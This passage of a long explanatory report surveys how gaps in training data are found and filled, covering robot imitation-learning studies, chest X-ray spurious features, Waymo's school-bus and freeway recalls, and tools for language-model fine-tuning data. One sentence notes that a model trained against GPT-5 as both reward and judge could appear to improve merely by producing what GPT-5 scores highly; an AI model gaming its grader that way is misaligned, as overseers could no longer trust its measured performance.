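The advantage varied a lot between tasks. With 100 new demonstrations, allocating by the curves beat an equal split by 27 points on one version of the cube task and by 0.1 points on picking up a toy tomato. In the tomato task the factors mattered about equally, and with 20 new demonstrations, dividing them in proportion to the slopes worked better (67.5 percent) than devoting them all to one pair (62.0 percent).

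On a real robot arm, the method raised success by up to 26 percent over the alternatives. The tasks included folding a towel and putting a computer mouse in a drawer. Each model had only about 15 trials, so even the largest differences amount to only a few trials.

The method did less well once the robot had plenty of data. For one peg task, the researchers doubled the starting data set to 480 demonstrations. With 500 new demonstrations, an equal split reached 63.0 percent and the best pair reached 56.5 percent. The best pair had reached 67.1 percent with 20 new demonstrations. The formula can't represent this decline because it always rises with n. Zha and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation and noisy tests. Every model also had the same number of training steps, so a larger data set meant fewer passes through each demonstration.

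The curves also take a lot of work to produce. Five factors in three groups required training 12 models and testing each one. If a demonstration takes two minutes, recording another hundred may be easier than working out which ones to record.

The curve can also be built without running the robot, by using image similarity in place of the success rate. For each test environment, you take the first camera image and measure its similarity to the training image with the closest embedding, then average these similarities over all the test environments. On three simulated tasks with 100 new demonstrations, this version averaged 66.9 percent success, compared with 68.6 percent for curves based on real success rates and 64.1 percent for an equal split, but it did worse than the equal split on one of the tasks. A high similarity can also just mean that the network's embeddings don't reflect the factor.

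Both versions need a list of factors and some existing data for each one. If nobody lists a factor, such as table height, there will be no curve for it.

### New places or more examples from the same ones?

Collecting data in new places varies factors that engineers haven't listed. A different kitchen has its own lamps, table height, clutter and wall colours, and these change together as they would when the model is in use.

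Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much robot models improve when they are trained on more environments and more demonstrations. In total, they recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and tested the models in more than 15,000 robot runs. For each of two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, they collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. They then trained models on different numbers of environments and different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested them in eight new environments.

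Performance in new environments kept improving as the number of training environments grew, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each environment was hardly better than using half. Unfamiliar objects were easier to handle than unfamiliar environments. With only eight training objects, scores on both tasks were above 0.8 out of 1 for new objects in a familiar room.

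The researchers recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of as many environments as possible, with a different object in each environment. They tested this on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts with new objects in new environments.

A simpler problem shows why extra examples from the same place soon stop helping. Suppose engineers want to estimate one number, such as how much brighter lemons look than tomatoes, from K photographs in each of M branches. The true value differs between branches with variance τ², and photographs within a branch vary around it with variance σ². The variance of the estimate is then

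τ²/M + σ²/(MK).

Increasing K shrinks only the second term. If τ² is 1, σ² is 4, and there are 32 branches with 50 photographs each, doubling the photographs per branch reduces the variance by about 4 percent, while doubling the number of branches halves it.

A model trained on data from a single setting can fail badly in another. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, tested a prosthetic hand that uses a wrist camera to determine when to close. They compared a model trained on real grasps, all recorded at a white table, with one trained entirely in varied simulated rooms. Twelve people made 1,800 attempts to pick up everyday objects in three scenes.

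| Scene | Trained on real grasps at a white table | Trained in simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 98% | 90% |
| White | 99% | 92% |
| Yellow | 0% | 95% |

In the yellow scene, the first model always closed the hand before it reached the object. The same model did well in the brown scene, which was also missing from its training data, so testing it only there would have suggested that it could handle new surroundings. The two models also had different designs, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall from 98 percent to zero. In the two easier scenes, success was 7 or 8 points lower with varied training.

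Variety has diminishing returns as well. In simulation, Shi and colleagues raised the number of training objects from 10 to 75, and success on new objects rose from 27 to 42 percent. Going from 75 to 100 added nothing. Each object also came with ten more demonstrations, so the amount of data grew along with the variety. *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained 76 models to fetch drinks and throw away rubbish, using between 1 and 16 kinds of object. Performance reached about 85 percent with 16 kinds and 50 demonstrations of each. Curves that level off fitted the results better than a power law did, which is a reason not to extrapolate factored scaling curves very far. But the study tried only five different numbers of objects per task, too few to establish which formula is right.

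Wu and colleagues also found that the choice of objects mattered. They compared 20 random sets of eight objects, and the sets with more varied shapes produced better models for throwing away rubbish, which comes in many shapes. Variety of shape made much less difference for fetching drinks.

Getting a robot to new places takes a lot of time and labor. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) note in *HubEgo-100K* that DROID, a robot data set, took 50 people 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes. Their own data set has 10,124 hours from about 15,500 environments, because 12,227 people recorded the video with phones worn on their heads while they worked. The paper doesn't yet test whether the video improves a robot.

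Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *EgoVerse* with a smaller collection of first-person video. With the robot demonstrations held fixed, neither eight hours of varied human video nor video of people doing the robot's task in the robot's setting brought a significant improvement on its own. Combining two hours of each did help, and adding more varied video helped further. Gao and colleagues' kitchen robot similarly needed both a broad collection of earlier data and demonstrations from its own kitchen.

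Punamiya and colleagues also varied the number of scenes from 1 to 16, with the same group of people in each scene. Once there was a moderate amount of video, new scenes reduced the model's error in unfamiliar scenes more than extra video from the old ones. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding, but the model was predicting people's hand movements, and the researchers say they still need to check the result on robots.

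Extra cameras are a much cheaper source of variety. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, recorded each simulated demonstration from up to five positions and treated each recording as a separate example. On one task, training on 25 demonstrations recorded by five cameras gave the same 42 percent success rate as training on 50 recorded by one. The robot used only the front camera in these tests, so the side views helped only through training. Extra cameras don't show the robot new places, however, so a robot that will work in several kitchens still needs data from each of them.

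Advice about which factors to vary doesn't always transfer between robots. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena, 2025) found that camera positions and the arrangement of objects were crucial. Zha and colleagues adapted π₀, a model already trained on many robot demonstrations, and their starting data already varied positions well. Varying the positions of the objects and the arm further brought little improvement, while lighting, table texture and other visual factors mattered most. The most useful data for a robot depends on what it has already learned, so general advice can't replace measuring which factors matter for that robot.

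### When variety does harm

Variety in how people perform a task can confuse a robot. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied the paths that a robot arm took towards an object while keeping the task the same. To compare paths by shape alone, they shifted, rotated and rescaled them so that they all ended at the same point and covered the same distance. They then measured the variety of the shapes as

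H = ln d + ln Σλᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the amounts of variation in independent directions and d is the effective number of directions, calculated in the same way as Yang and colleagues' effective rank. H grows when there are more kinds of path and when the paths lie farther apart.

For a robot that learned to stack cubes from scratch, success rose with H at first and then fell. Some variety helped the arm recover when it strayed from its usual path, but too much gave it no clear path to follow. The best H was lower with more demonstrations. For a model with extensive earlier training, success fell almost steadily as H rose. On a real robot, stacking cubes again worked best with moderate variety, while putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer worked best with the least.

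This is consistent with the results on scenes and objects. A demonstration in a new kitchen shows the robot what to do with a new input, whereas a new path gives it a second answer to an input it already had. If half the demonstrations go left around a cup and half go right, the robot can't tell from the image which side to choose. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which sends the arm straight into the cup. Modern robot models can represent several possible paths, but they may still switch between them halfway.

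More training examples can't remove this kind of uncertainty when it comes from something the input doesn't record. *Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that predict radio coverage from maps. If the maps omit building materials, some error remains however good the training is, and engineers have to add the missing information to the input to remove it.

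Conflicting methods may also explain a failure in Punamiya and colleagues' experiments, where human video made two robots better at packing groceries but a third worse. The researchers suspect that the third robot's build forced it to pack differently from the people in the video.

Adding data from a new source can harm a model by introducing spurious features. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added a second hospital's X-rays and trained again. They tested both versions on images from both hospitals, which should have favoured the models trained on both. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, and in 51 percent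 of cases when the researchers kept the number of training images the same.

This happens because diseases are more common at some hospitals than others. In one of the four collections, 6.8 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3 percent in another. A model trained on both can do better on average by working out where an X-ray came from and predicting pneumonia more often for the first collection. One network needed only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels to tell which of two pairs of hospitals an image came from with 99.6 percent accuracy. Combining the collections made the hospital a spurious feature, which it could not be when all the data came from one place.

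In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for the groups where that guess would be wrong. This suggests that the models used the hospital as a clue. Some of the harm could have a simpler explanation, though, because adding a hospital with few sick patients makes a model predict disease less often everywhere.

Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients' X-rays until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases, but the combined data beat a single hospital's in only 33 of them. Where the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing often made results worse, probably because it removed images. When they kept the number of images fixed, balanced data from two hospitals did worse than data from one in 16 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent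 for unbalanced data.

Collecting balanced data is therefore better than balancing it afterwards. If the supermarket lacks photos of lemons under yellow light, staff should photograph all four fruits in the second branch, in about the same proportions as in the first, so that the model doesn't learn to treat yellow light as a sign of a lemon.

### Choosing examples from a pool

Active learning is an older way to spend a limited budget. An algorithm searches a large pool of unlabelled examples for those whose labels should improve the model most. These might be the examples that the model is least certain about, or those for which several models give different predictions. A person labels them, the engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats.

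Choosing which examples to label by the model's uncertainty works well when the missing variation is present but rare in the unlabelled pool. If one photograph in a thousand shows yellow light, labelling a thousand at random will yield about one such photograph. Selecting the photographs the model is uncertain about may find many more, but it will miss any on which the model is confidently wrong.

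Active learning can't fill a gap that the pool shares with the training data. In the linear model where x₂ always equals x₁, a single label makes all the fitted models agree on the rest of the pool. The algorithm then has no basis for ranking the remaining examples, and labelling all of them would leave the weights just as uncertain.

Robot demonstrations rarely come with a pool of unlabeled data, because the person who records the input also supplies the label by moving the arm. Someone has to choose conditions such as the kitchen, the lamp and the fork before recording, and Zha and colleagues' method is meant for that decision. A hospital may instead have a million scans on file and little of its doctors' time to label them, so active learning suits it better.

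The supermarket could use both. It would first decide that it needs images from the second branch and have the till there record customers' fruit for a week. Active learning could then pick a few hundred of those images for staff to label. Staff should also label a random sample to measure the till's ordinary error rate.

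## What do the Waymo recalls show about repairing gaps after deployment?

Collecting more data repairs a failure only if missing data caused it. Once a system is in use, engineers see the failure first and have to work out the cause, often while the system keeps running. A well-documented example is how Waymo's robotaxis behaved around American school buses. When a school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm (a sign that swings out from its side), other drivers generally have to wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In many of the reported incidents, Waymo's cars stopped for the bus but drove on too early.

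### From the first incident to the second federal inquiry

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

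The school district in Austin, Texas, had evidence of many more, because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the district had documented by late November. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual pickup and drop-off times for students. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one incident, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

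By then Waymo had already changed its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, gives the dates. Waymo's monitoring first detected an event on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident and possibly the same event. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found a cause. They updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

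Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo took 12 days to install it everywhere.

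In December, Waymo also spent half a day recording school buses and their lights, the step in the case that most resembles filling a gap in training data. The violations continued in January. The district had counted 20 by early that month, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and 23 by 23 January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began its own investigation (Education Week, 2026).

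On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

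### Was anything missing from the training data?

Waymo's recall report describes a conflict between waiting for school buses and not holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could drive on if its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify cars waiting for a school bus as blocking.

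If this account is right, the cars had recognised the bus and responded to it, so more pictures of school buses would not have helped. Waymo instead changed the cars' priorities so that waiting for the bus outranks getting out of its way.

Training data may still have contributed if the new prediction method is a trained model whose examples included too few cars waiting beside school buses, but the recall report gives no details. The gap in testing is clearer. Waymo's checks before the August release evidently missed how the new predictions and the old feature would interact near a stopped school bus. Combinatorial testing is designed to catch this kind of interaction.

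The best-documented January incident had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

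The agent's mistake is an operating fault, and training the car on more images can't correct a person's answer. More images might make the question unnecessary if the car asked because it couldn't interpret the lights. But Waymo may instead have programmed its cars to ask in such situations even when their software can classify the lights with high confidence. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't establish why the car asked, and it is still investigating the cause.

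The engineer Missy Cummings has suggested another explanation, according to thevergetoday. She suspects that robotaxi companies are moving to end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns from human driving how to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The school-bus incidents look to her like a result of that change. Waymo's recall report describes a more specific fault. If she is right, though, adding more recordings of ordinary driving could make the problem worse. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, as five did on 12 January, and a model that imitates them could learn to do the same.

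### Why new data can't repair the wrong part

A small calculation shows why the diagnosis matters. Let p be the probability a car gives to the bus's signals being active, and q the probability it gives to being in the bus's way. Suppose it stays where it is if

w · p > 2q,

and otherwise drives on. The weight w is how much importance the designers gave to waiting for a school bus. Waymo hasn't published its real rule, which is surely more complicated, so both the rule and the numbers below are invented.

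| Situation | p | q | w | w · p | 2q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new predictions | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | Stays |
| After the new predictions | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 | Drives on |
| The same, with perfect recognition of the lights | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Drives on |
| The same as the second row, with a higher weight | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.85 | 1.2 | Stays |
| Higher weight, but low sun hides the lights | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Drives on |

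In the third row, the engineers have collected so many pictures of school buses that the car detects the lights with certainty, but it still drives on. More data about the lights can't change this, because p can't exceed 1, but raising the weight w does. In the last row, the weight is already high and the car drives on because it can't make out the lights, so it needs pictures of buses in low sun. If a remote assistant wrongly answers "No", p becomes 0 and the car drives on however large w is.

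A wrong diagnosis can also make a repair look successful. After training on the new pictures, the car would recognise lights more accurately in test photographs of buses, and the engineers might conclude that they had fixed the problem. They would discover the mistake only by testing whether the full driving system keeps the car stopped.

Engineers can check the diagnosis before collecting any data. They replay a recorded incident in a simulator, replace one component's output with the correct value, and see whether the car still drives on. If it drives on even when the simulator supplies the true state of the lights, the fault is elsewhere. If the car waits, engineers need to find out why it didn't have the correct information during the incident. It may have lacked training examples, but a dirty camera or a mistaken assistant would have the same effect.

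The December recordings could therefore have helped only with failures to recognise the lights, and half a day of recording covers little of the range of weather and lighting that a robotaxi encounters. No public document establishes whether Waymo trained on the recordings, or whether the cars in January ran software that used them. This makes the January violations poor evidence about whether collecting data works.

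### What the public evidence can't settle

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update is compatible with a large improvement. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, and the query opened about 50 weeks after the update was complete. If the regulator had counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 21 in the 50 weeks, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80 percent. The real majority may have been much larger. The regulator treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

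There also seems to have been some improvement in Austin, where the school district documented 19 incidents between the start of the school year and late November, and only four more by 23 January. But the later period included the Christmas holidays, and the repair was supposed to have removed the fault, so even four violations are too many.

Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March has similar problems. A citation requires someone to record the violation and an authority to act on it, and the first event in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to one. Schools also close for much of the summer, when there are fewer school buses to encounter. The claim is encouraging, but the number of violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus would be far more informative, and Waymo would need to publish both counts.

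Waymo also points to its overall safety record. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, quotes its safety chief as saying that its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers. More recently, Waymo has claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Both claims could be true while the cars still handle school buses badly, because encounters with stopped buses are such a small part of all driving that failures there barely affect the average. The violations that Waymo described in its recall report caused no collisions, so they don't appear in crash statistics.

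The comparison with human drivers at school buses is more relevant. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures. The other five vehicles on 12 January show that people also pass buses illegally, but not whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars.

The NTSB may eventually answer some of these questions. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. He had already concluded that the December recall didn't fully solve the problem.

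### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo issued four more recalls in 2026 for situations that its cars handled badly. The remedies varied widely.

| Recall | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | On faster roads, cars could detect deep water and slow down without stopping | Avoid times and places with a high risk of flooding, while developing a final remedy |
| Freeway construction zones, June | Cars drove past closure signs or between cones into construction zones | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds, plus operating changes |
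| Closed freeway lanes, November | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Stay off freeways, while developing a final remedy |
| Police hand signals, November | A car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer | A software update, finished before the recall |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. Because the car had already detected the water, generated pictures of flooded streets, like those from Waymo's simulator, would have added little if they only taught it to do that. They might have helped if it had misjudged the depth. Also on 20 April, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when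 its cars could drive. In effect, it removed a condition from the operational design domain instead of teaching the cars to handle it.

The construction-zone recall is the most plausible case of a data gap. In Phoenix in April, six cars failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The update it began installing in June addressed both possible causes. Waymo also introduced better ways of identifying planned construction and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. Making these changes together makes sense when people's safety is at stake, but if the problem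 returns, outsiders can't tell which part of the repair was inadequate.

Waymo's cars resumed freeway driving from 25 June, but the problem returned. The company later listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's regulator called the cars' driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

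The recall over hand signals may involve another kind of fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The published description of the fault fits two explanations. If the software did not retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view, more pictures of hand signals would not help. More pictures might help if it misread the signal when the officer reappeared.

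Keeping cars away from a hazard is easier to verify than retraining them. A robotaxi that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever caused it to do so before. But the restriction makes the service less useful, and the fault remains when the cars return. The Austin school district had asked for this kind of restriction in November 2025, but the car that passed the bus on 12 January was driving during the morning pick-up.

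## How are gaps found and filled for language models and agents?

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but chatbot developers have much less control over what people type. They also find it harder to list the conditions their model will operate under. Text tasks vary in topic, language, format and the skills they require. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, the environment varies too. Few of these dimensions have natural units, as the distance to a ship does. No instrument measures how much legal reasoning a question needs, and one person may count algebra as a single skill while another divides it into twenty.

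A language model first learns from a collection of text far too large for anyone to read. Engineers then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task. Much of the work on finding gaps concerns this smaller set. Suppose the supermarket fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails, using 5,000 old emails and the staff's replies. If hardly any of those emails mention allergies, the model may answer questions about allergies badly, even though 5,000 examples seems like enough.

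### Scoring the data against a goal

Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, describe GoalCover, a Microsoft system that looks for gaps before any fine-tuning takes place. For the supermarket, it would work like this:

1. The engineers state a goal, such as "answer customers' questions accurately". A language model asks what they mean by it, for example whether answers should include allergy warnings, until the goal is specific enough.
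2. The language model splits the goal into subgoals that don't overlap and that someone could test separately, such as "explains refunds" and "warns about allergens".
3. An evaluator model scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for a direct demonstration, and explains each score.
4. If the average score for a subgoal is below a threshold, another model reads the explanations of the low scores and summarises what the examples lack.
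5. A generator writes new examples to supply what is missing, and a checking model rejects or revises the poor ones.

To test the scoring, the researchers removed examples containing certain keywords from public data sets and looked at which scores fell. When they removed health bills from a collection of bills from the US Congress, the score for healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022, while the scores for two other subgoals hardly moved. In all six such tests, on legal, medical and programming data, the targeted subgoal fell the most. The paper gives an average fall of 25.6 percent for targeted subgoals and 2.1 percent for the others. (The six targeted falls it lists range from 9 to 91 percent and actually average 32.)

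These tests show that the evaluator can recognise relevant examples, but not that a model trained on the reduced data would do worse. The average score can also rise even when relevant material is removed, because it measures the share of relevant material and not the amount. When the researchers removed bills that mention money, only a quarter of the collection remained, yet the average healthcare score rose from 0.232 to 0.281. The summed scores show that about 69 percent of the healthcare material had gone, so it is useful to check both the average and the sum.

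The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B, an openly available language model, to summarise government reports for investors. GPT-5 scored the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Only the reports that fit the subgoals | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Generated examples | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Generated examples and all original reports | 11,425 | 3.92 |
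| Generated examples and the reports that fit | 6,584 | 4.20 |

The largest improvement over the original data came from removing more than half of it, which doesn't fill a gap. The generated examples did well for such a small set, but the researchers didn't compare them with examples generated without the gap analysis, so the analysis may not explain the result. When the researchers scored ten kinds of report separately, adding generated examples to the filtered reports raised the score for one kind by 0.02, left three unchanged and lowered six. GPT-5 provided both the evaluation scores and the training reward, so a model that had only learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly would also appear to improve.

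### Starting from a model's mistakes

GoalCover examines the data without checking what the model can already do. A model trained on much of the web may give good allergy warnings without any examples from the supermarket. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from test results instead. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1 percent of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 percent of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

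EvalTree uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question needs, then groups similar descriptions and repeatedly divides the groups into smaller ones. This produces a tree in which "algebra" might branch into "four operations" and "abstract algebra". Starting at the top, EvalTree tests whether the evaluated model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group as a weakness only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all its large enough subgroups. If the model is weak only at abstract algebra, EvalTree therefore reports abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

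This is slice discovery applied to skills, and it carries the same risk of false discoveries. EvalTree runs many significance tests without correcting for their number, and Zeng and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate.

They then had a language model write two sets of new training questions, one based on a general description of the skill the benchmark tests and the other on the weaknesses EvalTree had found. The targeted set raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the general set did. It also did slightly better than training on questions drawn from the benchmark. This is better evidence than GoalCover's that filling gaps helps, because the two generated sets were the same size and only the guidance for writing them differed.

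A reported weakness may come from a flaw in the test rather than in the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at handling sensitive communication. Zeng and colleagues found that many of these requests were toxic and that voters tended to prefer models that complied. Collecting training data to raise GPT-4's ranking here would teach it to answer toxic requests.

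### Measuring what the examples teach

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, need neither a list of subgoals nor a set of test results. They measure diversity using gradients. The gradient of an example describes how the model's error on it changes as each weight changes, so it determines how training on the example would adjust the weights. If ℓ(z) is the error on example z, then one training step on z reduces the error on another example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

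∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

Two examples with similar gradients change a model in similar ways during training, even if they look different. Jung and colleagues compute each example's gradient in a small language model, compress it to 1,024 numbers, and calculate the Vendi score of the results. They call this measure G-Vendi.

In the two-feature model, G-Vendi is 1 if x₂ is always 0, because every gradient then lies along the same line. If half the examples are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the score is 2, as long as the model still makes errors on them.

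For language, gradients can differ a lot from ordinary embeddings. "Three crates of lemons weigh 4 kilos each" and "four nurses each work 3 shifts" share few words, but both lead to 3 × 4. To test which kind of variety helps, the researchers generated two collections of maths problems. One started from many different problems, and the other from many different personas, imagined characters who shape the story. The scores below are for samples of 10,000 problems, with accuracy measured relative to a model trained on a much larger pool.

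| | Many problems, few personas | Few problems, many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Relative accuracy on unfamiliar tests | 54.8% | 38.2% |

The collection with more varied stories scored higher on the embedding measure but produced the worse model. Across more than 300 training runs, G-Vendi was also the best predictor of performance on unfamiliar tests. In maths, its rank correlation with performance was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a measure based on lists of skills and 0.75 for the Vendi score of embeddings. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.89 for G-Vendi and 0.84 for the Vendi score of embeddings. Models trained on a varied set of 10,000 maths problems often did better than models trained on a less varied set of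 100,000. On tests that resembled the training data, the size of the set mattered more than its variety.

Neither of the other systems has evidence comparable to G-Vendi's. Zeng and colleagues showed that the weaknesses they found on MATH generally reappeared on a separate set of college maths problems. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues didn't test whether GoalCover's scores predict performance on tasks outside the stated goal. But G-Vendi's correlations come from samples of similar quality, all drawn from the same generated pool. The correlations could be much weaker between data sets from different sources, where a more varied set may also contain more mistakes. In the maths experiments, even the unfamiliar tests contained only maths problems.

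Jung and colleagues generate more varied data by first clustering the existing examples by gradient. A language model writes new problems after seeing five old ones, and the system keeps only those that fall in the less populated half of the clusters. It then repeats the process. Ordinary generation stopped improving the trained model somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while this method was still helping at a million. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on the resulting problems, averaged 75.3 percent on seven maths tests. A similar model whose training answers came from a generator 20 times as large averaged 72.8 percent.

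The method can add examples to a sparse region, but a region with no examples has no cluster for it to add to. GoalCover's list of subgoals can include such a region, provided a person or language model thinks of it. It therefore makes sense to use a list to look for what is missing, test results to see which gaps matter, and gradients to avoid generating many examples that teach the same thing.

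Generated examples also need correct answers. Jung and colleagues had a model solve each maths problem three times and kept the problem if at least two answers agreed, but this check misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. *CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026) avoids this problem for questions about cause and effect, whose answers follow from stated probabilities by fixed rules. It compares the mix of question types with the target mix and generates the missing types. A program calculates each answer before language models help turn the problem into a story. The system then translates the story back into formal terms and keeps the story only if the program gets the same answer.

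CaDO can also repair existing examples. In a data set with planted errors, CaDO changed 6 correct labels to wrong ones, while a GPT judge changed 77. The approach works only where a program can calculate the answer, which rules out most emails from customers.

### Missing languages in safety data

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the examples for this training have gaps too. A model that has seen refusals mostly in English has to combine a kind of harm with another language, such as Hausa, when it may never have seen the two together. Many developers cite tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe outside English.

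Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked such claims for Hausa, Swahili and French. They examined 20 data sets and assessed each language in a data set separately. They listed six categories of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content, so at least four of the 12 combinations of African language and harm were empty.

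The number of examples can also overstate coverage. Some text described by its creators as written by native speakers turned out to be machine-translated from English, and the same text reappeared in several data sets under different names. Augmenting data by translation keeps the original label, so it fails if the translated sentence no longer means the same thing. In one project that used the same steps for Swahili and Hausa, the Swahili translations comfortably met the project's quality standard, but a set of Hausa translations didn't. Translated English examples are also unlikely to contain insults or slang that exist only in Hausa.

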